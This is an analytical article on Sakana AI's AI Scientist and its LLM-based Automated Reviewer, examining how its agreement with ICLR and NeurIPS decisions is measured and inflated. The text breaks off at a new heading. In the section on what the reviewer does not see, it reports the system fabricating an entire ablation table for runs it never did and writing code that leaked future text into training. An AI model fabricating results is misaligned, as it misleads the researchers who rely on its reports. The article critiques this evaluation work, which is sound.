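# The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer and AI-Written Papers at Real Venues

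## The AI Scientist, conference review and how a reviewer is scored

The AI Scientist is software that produces complete machine-learning research papers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, propose an idea, write the code to test it, draft the manuscript and then review the draft. The component that reviews the draft, called the Automated Reviewer, returns scores and a decision to accept or reject, as a referee for a scientific conference does.

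The developers have used the Automated Reviewer's scores as evidence that the system writes passable papers, and that its papers improve as language models improve. They have also sent three of its papers to human referees, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the Automated Reviewer's judgements match those of human referees, and on how hard it is to get a paper past human referees.

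Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the system in *The AI Scientist* in August 2024, along with a reviewer that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sakana AI announced the result with human referees in March 2025 in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), and the trade outlet R&D World (2025) had covered it by 17 March. The peer-reviewed paper came from a second version of the system, v2, and Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) published the technical report on v2 in April. *Nature* published the full account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in March 2026. In it, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe both versions of the system and test a new reviewer that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. Findings about the 2024 reviewer do not automatically apply to the 2026 reviewer.

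### From idea to reviewed manuscript

The first version starts from a human-written code template, a small working program that trains a model on a standard task, such as a text generator that learns from Shakespeare's works. The language model proposes research directions that build on the template and adds them to an archive. Each entry contains a description, an experiment plan and the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

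In the experiment step, a coding assistant named Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in order, taking notes on each in the style of a lab journal. If a run crashes or exceeds its time limit, Aider gets the error message and up to four more attempts. In the write-up step, Aider turns the notes and plots into a paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section. Up to twenty rounds of literature search supply the related work and missing citations. Finally, in the review step, the Automated Reviewer reads the text of the finished PDF and grades it.

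The system is then meant to add the review scores to the archive, so that later ideas can build on earlier results. In the 2024 experiments, Lu and colleagues skipped this step and generated ideas without waiting for reviews. This let them run the work in parallel, and they saw no drop in average review score.

Someone had to write a new template for every new topic, and v2 removes that requirement. It begins with a proposal that resembles the abstract of a paper, consults the literature while forming it, and writes its own starting code. Its experiments also branch, where those of the first version ran in a single line. Yamada and colleagues organise them as a tree in which each node is one attempt, with its plan, script, results and figures. A node counts as buggy if its code fails, or if a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) finds fault with its plots. The system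 tries to repair some buggy nodes and to refine the working ones. The search passes through four stages:

- a first working prototype;
- tuning of settings such as the learning rate;
- the main experiments;
- ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes.

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the node that seeds the next stage. Producing a paper takes from several hours to about fifteen.

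Before the Automated Reviewer scores a v2 paper, other language models have helped choose which experiments to continue and have criticised the figures.

### How a conference decides

In computer science, the most prestigious publications appear more often at conferences than in journals. Leading machine learning conferences include the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Both use double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not know each other's identities.

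Each paper goes to several reviewers, who fill in a form. On the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2022, which the Automated Reviewer also follows, reviewers summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and ask the authors questions. They also score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 to 10, and rate their own confidence. On the overall scale, 3 means reject, 4 and 5 are borderline, and 6 is a "weak accept", for a technically solid paper with no major concerns. Authors then reply to the reviews, and reviewers may change their scores.

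An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads all this and writes a meta-review, which is a summary judgement with a recommendation. ICLR requires area chairs to base the meta-review on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment of the paper. For borderline papers, it also encourages them to meet online with the reviewers. A good average score therefore makes acceptance likely but does not guarantee it.

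ICLR reviews papers on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews, and it publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but lets authors decide whether to release the reviews of rejected ones. In the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues describe ICLR as the only main machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions. So they tested their reviewer, which uses NeurIPS guidelines, against ICLR's decisions.

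ICLR (2026) reported that it accepted 5,355 of that year's 19,525 valid submissions, a rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew about 5,000 papers before any decision, and the conference removed several hundred more for rule violations. Of the 13,763 papers that did receive a decision, it accepted 39%. A test that compares a reviewer's decisions with the conference's can only use papers the conference decided on, so acceptances tend to be more common in the test set than among all submissions.

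Workshops are smaller themed events held alongside the main conference. ICLR describes them as an informal venue for work in progress. The v2 papers went to a workshop named "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which in 2025 collected studies of deep learning falling short in practice. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* limited papers to four pages, against nine at NeurIPS, and did not require reviewers to read the appendix. The process was also quick, as ICLR suggested 3 February as the submission date for workshop papers and required workshops to post their accepted papers by 5 March. Sakana AI notes that the workshop had none of the back-and-forth between authors and reviewers usual at a main conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference that year.

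### Why the developers wanted an automatic score

Human review on this scale is slow and takes a lot of expert time. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. Authors submitted their papers by 24 September 2025. After a data leak, the organisers extended the schedule and aimed to announce decisions before 26 January 2026. In its policies for 2027, ICLR warns that machine learning has so many newcomers that there may not be enough qualified reviewers for all the papers people want to publish.

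The AI Scientist would quickly add to the number of papers needing review. In one 2024 run using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, it turned 51 ideas into 38 finished papers for about $250. With three human referees per paper, that run alone would have required 114 reviews. The 2024 automated reviewer produced each review for 25 to 50 cents. Sakana AI says it built the reviewer to evaluate AI-generated science at scale "without exhausting human reviewers".

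Cost would matter less if a quick objective check could replace the referees. A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, and code can be tested, but there is no comparable check for a research paper. ICLR distinguishes a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, from its significance, which is "entirely subjective". A paper's real impact often shows only years later. The developers therefore measured how often the Automated Reviewer's verdicts matched past conference decisions.

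### Measuring agreement with the conference

In an invented example, a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers and rejects the other 70. An automated reviewer reads the same 100 papers and accepts 35.

| | Conference accepted | Conference rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 21 (true positives) | 14 (false positives) | 35 |
| Reviewer rejects | 9 (false negatives) | 56 (true negatives) | 65 |
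| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

"True" and "false" here mean only that the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the conference's decision. If the reviewer accepted an excellent paper that the conference rejected, that paper still counts as a false positive.

All the usual measures below except the last follow from these four counts. The right-hand column gives the result for a reviewer that rejects every paper.

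| Measure | Meaning | Invented reviewer | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of the conference's rejected papers that the reviewer accepts | 14/70 = 0.20 | 0 |
| False negative rate | Share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer rejects | 9/30 = 0.30 | 1 |
| Recall | Share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer accepts | 21/30 = 0.70 | 0 |
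| Precision | Share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference also accepted | 21/35 = 0.60 | undefined |
| Accuracy | Share of all papers on which the two agree | 77/100 = 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares judged correctly among accepted and among rejected papers | (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 0.60 × 0.70)/(0.60 + 0.70) = 0.65 | 0 |
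| AUC | Chance that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the most intuitive of these and the easiest to misread. The blanket rejecter reaches 70%, only seven points behind a reviewer that actually sorts the papers, because most of the papers were rejects. In real data, rejecting everything gives 59% accuracy on the 500 ICLR 2022 papers that Lu and colleagues used for the 2024 reviewer. On the two sets in the Nature paper, it gives 65% (papers from 2017 to 2024) and 56% (papers from 2025). The Automated Reviewer's accuracy has to be compared with these baselines, not with zero.

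Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight, so a reviewer that gives every paper the same decision scores 0.50. The supplement to the Nature paper, included in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), describes a slightly different procedure, which randomly discards papers from the larger group until the two groups are the same size, then computes ordinary accuracy. On average, the two methods give the same result.

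The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on accept decisions. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two numbers, so a reviewer needs both decent precision and decent recall to score well. The 56 correct rejections are not counted, so F1 penalizes leniency much less than strictness. A reviewer that accepts all 100 papers has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.30, for an F1 of 0.46, while one that rejects them all has an F1 of 0.

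AUC, short for "area under the curve", uses the reviewer's scores rather than its accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose the invented reviewer gave every paper a 7, a 6 or a 4, and accepted those with 6 or more. Of the 30 papers the conference accepted, 14 got a 7, 7 got a 6 and 9 got a 4. Of the 70 it rejected, 2 got a 7, 12 got a 6 and 56 got a 4. Pairing every accepted paper with every rejected one makes 2,100 pairs. The accepted paper has the higher score in 1,344 of them, and the two tie in 616. Counting each tie as half gives 1,652 out of 2,100, or 0.79. A value of 0.50 would mean that the scores predict the conference's decisions no better than chance. Since AUC does not depend on the reviewer's accept threshold, it can show that a reviewer ranks papers sensibly even when that threshold is badly placed.

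Some of these numbers also change when the reviewer stays the same and only the papers change. If the error rates stay at 0.20 and 0.30 but the conference accepts just 10 papers in 100, the reviewer accepts 7 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Balanced accuracy is still 0.75, but F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.40 and precision falls from 0.60 to 0.28, so nearly three in four of the papers the reviewer accepts are ones the conference would reject. The share of papers in a pool that the venue would accept is called the base rate, and nobody knows it in advance for papers written by a machine. If most of what the machine writes is weak, an "accept" from its reviewer means much less than an "accept" for an ordinary conference submission.

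## How the Automated Reviewer turns a manuscript into a decision

In both the 2024 and 2026 versions of the Automated Reviewer, a program extracts the text from the PDF, a language model fills in a conference review form five times, and the model then merges the five reviews into one. The two versions use different models and instructions, and they differ in how they turn the merged review into an accept or reject decision.

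### From PDF to meta-review

The extraction step uses PyMuPDF, a software library that pulls the raw text out of a PDF. It does not capture plots, so, as Lu and colleagues note, the model has to rely on what the paper's text says about its figures.

The model then receives two prompts. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the task, gives it the role of an AI researcher reviewing for "a prestigious ML venue". The main prompt contains the NeurIPS review form with its guidelines, optional examples of human reviews, and the paper. The developers copied the form so closely that it still includes the notice that reviews of accepted papers will become public.

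The model fills in the review form and gives a decision in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. Lu and colleagues print the 2024 reviewer's output for one of the system's own papers, which proposes a change to diffusion models (generators that turn noise into data step by step). The paper got 3 out of 4 each for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall score of 5 out of 10. The decision was "Reject", although 5 means "borderline accept" on the NeurIPS scale. Because the score and the decision can conflict, whoever runs the reviewer has to choose which one to use.

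A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt produces a somewhat different review every time. The Automated Reviewer uses this to collect five reviews of each paper. Sakana AI calls them independent because the model writes each one without seeing the others, but all five come from the same model with identical prompts. Merging them can reduce the effect of random variation, but it does little to correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as favoring papers with long experiment sections. Human referees share some biases too, but they differ in their training and favorite topics.

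In the last step, the same model is prompted to act as an area chair and combine the five reviews into one meta-review in the same format. Its instructions are to be "critical and cautious", look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. The prompt template in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* has slots for the five reviews and the NeurIPS guidelines, but not for the paper. Unlike a human area chair, the automated one works only from the reviews, so it cannot catch a flaw that all five missed.

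### The 2024 and 2026 configurations

In 2024, GPT-4o revised each review before the merging step. Lu and colleagues gave it up to five rounds of self-reflection, prompting it to check its review for accuracy and soundness and improve it. They told it to keep to the spirit of the first draft unless there were glaring problems, and let it stop early if it had nothing to change. The main prompt included one example review from ICLR's 2022 reviewing guidelines.

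For their main results, Lu and colleagues ignored the decision field and accepted every paper with an overall score of at least 6. That cut-off, a "weak accept", is roughly the average score of accepted papers.

The 2026 reviewer, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, is simpler. It runs on o4-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, which the developers chose as a cost-efficient option. They dropped the self-reflection and the example review, and the decision now comes directly from the meta-review.

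| | 2024 reviewer | 2026 reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
| Instruction for doubtful papers | Reject | None |
| Example reviews in the prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Rounds of self-reflection | 5 | 0 |
| Reviews merged per paper | 5 | 5 |
| Rule for accepting | Overall score of 6 or more | Decision in the meta-review |

After the role description, the 2024 system prompt (second row of the table) instructed the model to be cautious and, if a paper was bad or the model was unsure, to "give it bad scores and reject it". The base prompt of the 2026 reviewer ends after the role description. The developers' tests show that a sentence like the 2024 rejection instruction can affect the reviewer's error rates more than any other change to the prompt.

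### What the reviewer does not see or do

The Automated Reviewer judges only the final text of a manuscript, without the code or experiment logs that the pipeline also produced. The developers withheld these because human referees typically judge the finished paper, and giving the automated one more material would make the comparison unfair. They add that logs could make reviews richer in future versions.

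That is a good reason when the aim is to compare the reviewer with ICLR's decisions, but a much weaker one when the reviewer grades papers that The AI Scientist wrote, because some of that system's typical faults show up only in the code or the logs. In its experiments on small language models, a common failure was code that leaked information about upcoming text to the model being trained, which made its predictions look far better than they were. Lu and colleagues also describe an early version that was told to always include ablations and sometimes made up a whole table of them when it had not run any. Such a table looks like a real one to a reviewer that sees only extracted text. They fixed this by telling the system to report only results it had observed, but still advised readers to check the implementation by hand before trusting a result.

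The paper on diffusion models is a milder case. One layer was supposed to enlarge its input but left the size unchanged. According to Lu and colleagues, the review only partly identified the paper's real shortcomings, through a request for more detail about that layer.

The reviewer also does no literature search and relies on what its model learned in training. If the novelty check at the idea stage misses an earlier paper with the same idea, the reviewer can catch the overlap only if its model can recall that paper. Overlap is harder to catch when the earlier paper appeared after the model's training data ends.

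The Automated Reviewer has no rebuttal stage. The model fills in the "questions" field as a human referee would, but nobody answers. Lu and colleagues say they could easily add an exchange with the author.

The "Vision-Language Model Reviewer" described by Yamada and colleagues is a part of v2 that checks figures while the system writes a paper, and is separate from the Automated Reviewer. It receives a screenshot of each figure, along with the caption and the passages that refer to the figure. It checks whether the caption matches the picture, looks for missing legends and unclear labels, and flags figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix. The system uses these comments to revise the draft, but the component gives no verdict on the paper.

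The developers did try showing figures to the Automated Reviewer itself. Balanced accuracy went from 0.72 to 0.69, well within the margin of error, and they left the feature out. (The F1 score they print for this variant, 0.46, does not fit its error rates, which imply about 0.64. Two digits may have switched places.)

### Model, prompt and threshold set the accept line

The developers chose the 2026 configuration by changing one component at a time and comparing the resulting decisions with ICLR's. The rows below, from the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, show the results for the choice of model and the instruction for doubtful papers.

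| Reviewer | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini, base prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini, told to accept when unsure | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| o4-mini, told to reject when unsure | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

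Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much use as a referee. Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o accepted only 3% of them, but it also rejected 88% of the papers ICLR had accepted, so its accuracy of 0.68 is barely better than the 0.65 for rejecting everything. The developers' numbers don't quite support their claim that o4-mini did best on all metrics. It led on balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher accuracy and fewer false positives, and Sonnet had fewer false negatives.

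The last three rows use the same model, and only the instruction about uncertainty changes. Encouraging o4-mini to accept when unsure raised its false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.88. Encouraging it to reject when unsure lowered the rate to 0.18, but the share of accepted papers it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. The developers concluded that neither instruction gave a meaningful improvement. For the stricter instruction, that is a fair description of how well the reviewer tells good papers from bad, since AUC stayed at 0.70 and balanced accuracy and F1 each moved by one point. But an "accept" under that instruction is much stronger evidence that a paper is good.

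Suppose The AI Scientist writes 100 papers and the conference would accept 10 of them. At the error rates in the table, the reviewer would accept about 49 papers with the base prompt, and the conference would agree on 8 or 9 of those, about one in six. With the stricter instruction, the reviewer would accept about 22, and the conference would agree on 6 of them, a little over one in four. The developers chose the more lenient of these two prompts for the final reviewer. I expect most people would want the stricter one for deciding whether a machine-written paper is good enough.

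The acceptance threshold has the same kind of effect. In 2024, Lu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted 95% of the papers ICLR had rejected, even though the prompt told it to reject when unsure. They attributed this to persistent over-optimism and treated a paper as accepted only if the model scored it 8 or higher. This lowered its false positive rate to 0.20 but raised its false negative rate from zero to 0.61.

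GPT-4o needed the opposite correction. By its own decisions, it accepted 4% of the rejected papers and turned down 76% of the accepted ones. With the cut-off at 6, those rates became 31% and 39%. Accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.66, while F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.57, above the developers' human benchmark of 0.49. Lu and colleagues highlight both the 70% accuracy and the F1 of 0.57, but the two figures come from different rules for accepting a paper.

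An "accept" from the Automated Reviewer therefore means little unless the reader knows which model, prompt and threshold produced it. The developers changed the acceptance standard again for the ICLR workshop by rewriting the prompt to reflect a workshop's lower requirements.

### The fall from 0.77 to 0.69

The developers also tested self-reflection, example reviews and merging multiple reviews on o4-mini. They report that only the version that merged five reviews improved on the single review by every measure, and they made it the final configuration. Its balanced accuracy was 0.77 ± 0.11, and 0.69 ± 0.04 in the larger test on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024.

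The two results are compatible, since 0.69 lies within the first result's margin. But there is also a reason to expect a fall. If nine reviewers all had a true balanced accuracy of 0.70, and each was tested with a standard error of 0.056 (equivalent to a margin of 0.11), the highest of the nine results would be about 0.78 on average, assuming independent errors. The top scorer would lead only by chance, so its expected score on new papers would be 0.70.

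The ablation closely resembles the imagined case. Not counting the prompt that favoured acceptance, the developers tried nine versions of the o4-mini reviewer, which scored between 0.66 and 0.77 and averaged 0.71. The margins are about what a sample of 100 papers would give. Reviewers that judge the same papers have some chance error in common, so the real inflation was probably smaller than in the imagined case.

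The 0.77 also depends partly on which papers the developers randomly discarded when calculating balanced accuracy. Averaging the two success rates directly, using the error rates they report, avoids this.

| o4-mini reviewer | Balanced accuracy as printed | Recomputed from the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Single review | 0.72 | 0.700 |
| With one round of self-reflection | 0.72 | 0.685 |
| With two rounds of self-reflection | 0.70 | 0.715 |
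| With one example review | 0.73 | 0.690 |
| With two example reviews | 0.68 | 0.675 |
| Three reviews merged | 0.66 | 0.710 |
| Five reviews merged | 0.77 | 0.745 |

In the printed column, merging three reviews seems to hurt and merging five seems to help a lot, which would be strange. In the recomputed column, the dip at three reviews disappears, the final configuration's lead over the next best version shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, and the fall from 0.77 to 0.69 shrinks by about a third.

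The 2024 tests give another reason to doubt these small differences. With GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues found that self-reflection and an example review each added about two percentage points of accuracy, while merging five reviews reduced variance but made no other substantial difference. With o4-mini, the developers concluded nearly the opposite. The two models may benefit from different things, but noise would also produce gains of this size.

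Merging reviews may still help a little, but in the larger test the five-review version had a false positive rate of 0.45 and a false negative rate of 0.17, almost the same as the 0.45 and 0.15 of a single review in the ablation. The developers report no single-review result for the larger test, so it is unclear how much the other four reviews contribute. The balanced accuracy of 0.69 from the larger test is the better estimate of the reviewer's overall performance, because it comes from far more papers and the developers did not pick it as the best of several results.

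## How closely its decisions match those of ICLR and of human committees

The developers have tested each version of the Automated Reviewer against ICLR's decisions. In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran the GPT-4o reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. For *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the developers ran the o4-mini reviewer on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, then on a set from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The 2025 set also seems to have held about 1,000 papers, since its 438 acceptances made up 44% of it.

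| | 2024 reviewer, ICLR 2022 | 2026 reviewer, 2017–2024 | 2026 reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Balanced accuracy is similar in all three columns, but the errors differ. The 2024 reviewer accepted roughly as many papers as ICLR did, whereas the 2026 reviewer is far more lenient. Its error rates imply that it accepted 58% of the papers from 2017 to 2024, compared with ICLR's 35%, and 66% of the papers from 2025, compared with ICLR's 44%.

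On the papers from 2017 to 2024, the reviewer's plain accuracy is 0.65, the same as rejecting every paper would give. The reviewer does sort papers better than chance, but it accepts too many rejected papers for its accuracy to exceed that baseline. On the 2025 papers, it beats rejecting every paper by seven points, mainly because a larger share of that set was accepted. If only 35% of the 2025 papers had been accepted, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 0.60, below the 0.65 from rejecting every paper.

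The developers report margins of about ±0.10 for accuracy and the error rates, which is what a sample of 100 papers would give. For 1,000 papers, the margin on accuracy should be about ±0.03, and the developers do not explain the difference. The AUC values in both papers also almost always equal the plain average of the two success rates. AUC reduces to that average when the only scores are accept and reject, so the developers probably computed it from the decisions rather than the 1-to-10 ratings. If so, it is the same as balanced accuracy and adds no separate evidence.

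### Whether the model already knew the decisions

ICLR's reviews and decisions are public, so a language model's training data may include them. In 2024, Lu and colleagues gave models the opening of old reviews and found that the models could not reproduce the rest. This rules out word-for-word memory of the reviews, but a model could still have learned that a paper succeeded.

The 2025 set is a better check, because o4-mini cannot have seen those decisions. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66. The developers concluded that some contamination may exist but had a minimal effect at most.

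With these sample sizes, the 95% interval around the three-point drop runs from a gain of about two points to a loss of about eight. The cause is also uncertain, since the papers themselves change from year to year. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict conference decisions from anonymised papers and compared them with commercial models. Both groups of models were much less accurate on papers from 2026 than on papers from 2025, so a drop of a few points between years can happen even if a model hasn't memorised any decisions.

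Konan and colleagues also looked for memorised decisions in GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model. It recognised many of the test papers, but its supposed recall of their decisions was no better than chance after adjusting for its tendency to answer "accept". It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on the rest. GPT-5.5 is a different model from o4-mini, but these results suggest that memorisation of past decisions is a minor problem. The 0.66 from 2025 avoids that problem anyway, so it is the better figure to quote.

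### Final copies of accepted papers, first drafts of rejected ones

A more serious problem is that the 2024 test used the original submissions of rejected papers but the final "camera-ready" copies of accepted ones, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Authors prepare a camera-ready copy after their paper is accepted, and it carries their names and usually includes changes made in response to the reviews. The model therefore read accepted papers in versions that had usually been improved and that showed signs of acceptance.

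Konan and colleagues audited the 2024 dataset for such signs.

| Sign in the document | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Author names visible | 100% | 0.6% |
| Institution named before the abstract | 53.8% | 0% |
| Acknowledgments section | 74.5% | 2.8% |
| Institution named in the acknowledgments | 48.9% | 0.9% |

The 2024 reviewer clearly was not just accepting papers with visible author names. Accepting only those papers would have given a balanced accuracy above 0.99, and the reviewer's was 0.65. Before Lu and colleagues moved its threshold, GPT-4o rejected 76% of the accepted papers, even though all of them had names on the front page.

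The names could still have affected its scores. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested this kind of effect on two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Each model reviewed the same manuscripts with no authors, with authors from prestigious institutions, and with authors from obscure invented ones. Average scores changed by less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. This is only slightly reassuring, because the models' scores barely changed with the quality of the paper either. When the models read text alone, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for clear accepts, borderline papers and clear rejects.

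Page headers are another possible giveaway, since the header of a camera-ready copy shows the venue that published it. Alharbi cropped the headers for this reason, but did not measure the effect of leaving them in. Lu and colleagues do not describe removing headers or names from the extracted text.

I think the revisions are the bigger worry. ICLR 2022 limited submissions to nine pages but allowed ten in the final version, and authors could use the extra page for experiments and explanations that referees asked for. Konan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only features such as length, number of references and mentions of figures. It predicted ICLR decisions with 61% accuracy on a balanced set, and length was the strongest sign of acceptance. They took accepted and rejected papers from the same stage of review, so a mismatch in versions cannot explain that result.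 In the 2024 test, the extra page would have added to any existing difference in length. A language model that favors long, complete papers would have scored better because of the mismatch, even if it made no use of authors' names.

Lu and colleagues wrote that OpenReview had only the camera-ready copies of the accepted papers. But according to the survey by Konan and colleagues, the original submissions of accepted papers from ICLR 2020 to 2023 were also public there, so Lu and colleagues could have avoided the flaw.

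The developers do not specify which versions of the papers they used in the 2026 test, so it is unclear whether the test repeats this problem. For ICLR 2024, the only public copies of accepted papers were camera-ready. For 2025, the last anonymous revision was also available, but the developers would have had to choose it deliberately. If they used camera-ready copies again, the 2025 result is free from the effect of memorised decisions but is still confounded by document version.

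*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which tested another automated reviewer on ICLR 2026 papers, avoided the problem by using only the PDF that the referees saw. But as of August 2026, Alharbi knew of no study that had measured how much the mismatch matters. The obvious experiment is to run the Automated Reviewer on both versions of the same accepted papers, which should be cheap for ICLR 2020 to 2023.

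One comparison gives weak, indirect evidence that the mismatch inflates results. Konan and colleagues got 64% accuracy from GPT-5.5 on the anonymised text of ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, slightly less than the 66% reported for the much older o4-mini. The newer model would normally be expected to do better, but the prompts and years also differ.

### The human baseline

The developers say the Automated Reviewer performs on par with human reviewers. The human figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which its programme chairs describe in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each paper to two committees, each with its own referees and area chair. Neither committee knew that the other existed. Of the 882 duplicated papers that reached the review stage, authors withdrew 118 after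 seeing the reviews. The developers excluded those, leaving 764.

| | Committee A accepted | Committee A rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee B accepted | 99 | 96 |
| Committee B rejected | 107 | 462 |

To get a human score, the developers treated committee A's decisions as correct and committee B as the reviewer under test. B accepted 99 of A's 206 acceptances and 96 of A's 558 rejections. This gives a false negative rate of 0.52, a false positive rate of 0.17 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65. (The developers print 0.66, which is also the result if the committees swap roles.)

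The two committees agreed on 561 of 764 papers, an accuracy of 0.73. Rejecting every paper would have matched committee A on 558, which is also 0.73. By plain accuracy, a full NeurIPS committee does no better than rejecting everything, which is a good reason to ignore this measure for both humans and machines.

The human baseline in this comparison is a whole committee that has read several reviews and the authors' replies, and has had the chance to discuss them. A single referee would probably predict the other committee's decision less well. In this respect the developers chose a demanding baseline, and the phrase "on par with human reviewers" understates how demanding it is.

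The baseline is rough in other respects. It comes from a different conference, with different papers and a lower acceptance rate, and no equivalent figure exists for ICLR. The developers warn that the comparison "is not exact" because the two pools of papers differ, but defend it as the only one possible. A flaw in the experiment may also make humans look less consistent than they are. Some authors focused on answering the more favourable set of reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher average score. This probably pushed some pairs of decisions further apart.

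The human committee and the Automated Reviewer made very different errors despite their equal balanced accuracy. The human committee had a false positive rate of 0.17 and a false negative rate of 0.52, so it rejected about half of the papers the other committee accepted and accepted few of the rest. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer had a false positive rate of 0.52 and a false negative rate of 0.17, so it accepted most of the good papers but also about half of the bad ones.

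When committee B accepted a paper, committee A agreed 51% of the time. If the Automated Reviewer kept its 2025 error rates on the same pool, committee A would agree with only 37% of its acceptances. Committee A would agree with 88% of its rejections, compared with 81% of committee B's. The tool is therefore better suited to screening out weak papers than to identifying good ones, so an "accept" for one of The AI Scientist's own papers should be trusted less than a rejection.

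### The higher F1 score

Both papers make their strongest claim about F1. In 2024, Lu and colleagues called the reviewer's F1 of 0.57 "superhuman" because the NeurIPS committees had scored 0.49. The 2026 reviewer scored 0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on those from 2025, and the developers found that both scores differed significantly from the human score in statistical tests.

However, F1 depends on the base rate, and acceptances were much more common in ICLR's pools than in the NeurIPS one. A reviewer that accepts too many papers can also get a relatively high F1. In the 2024 test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted nearly everything and had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely above chance, but its F1 of 0.55 was also "superhuman".

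To compare the scores fairly, they need to refer to the same base rate. If *b* is the share of acceptances in the pool, *p* the false positive rate and *n* the false negative rate, then

F1 = 2*b*(1 − *n*) / [*b* + *b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

At the NeurIPS base rate of 27%, the 2026 reviewer's error rates on the older papers give 0.448 / 0.823, or 0.54. The last column of the table gives the result of the same formula for each test.

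| | Acceptances in the pool | F1 as printed | F1 of accepting everything | F1 at a 27% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second NeurIPS committee | 27% | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 2024 reviewer, ICLR 2022 | 37–41% | 0.57 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2026 reviewer, 2017–2024 | 35% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 2026 reviewer, 2025 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

(The ranges for ICLR 2022 reflect a small inconsistency in the source. The accuracy printed for rejecting everything implies 41% acceptances, while the reviewer's error rates fit about 37%.)

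The adjustment removes most of the automated reviewers' lead over the human committee. The 2024 reviewer's lead shrinks from 0.08 to less than 0.01. The 2026 reviewer's lead falls from 0.13 to 0.05 on the older papers and from 0.17 to 0.02 on the 2025 papers. The developers' 95% intervals for the unadjusted leads extend about 0.07 on either side. If the adjusted leads are about as uncertain, none of them differs significantly from zero.

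The adjustment assumes that the reviewer would make errors at the same rates on NeurIPS papers, which nobody has checked. It is still better than comparing F1 scores from pools with different base rates. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* makes a similar correction, re-weighting its results to the conference's natural acceptance rate. The developers note in the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that the difference between the pools could explain why the reviewer's F1 is higher than the human one, and the arithmetic suggests that it explains most of the gap.

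### "No significant difference" is not equality

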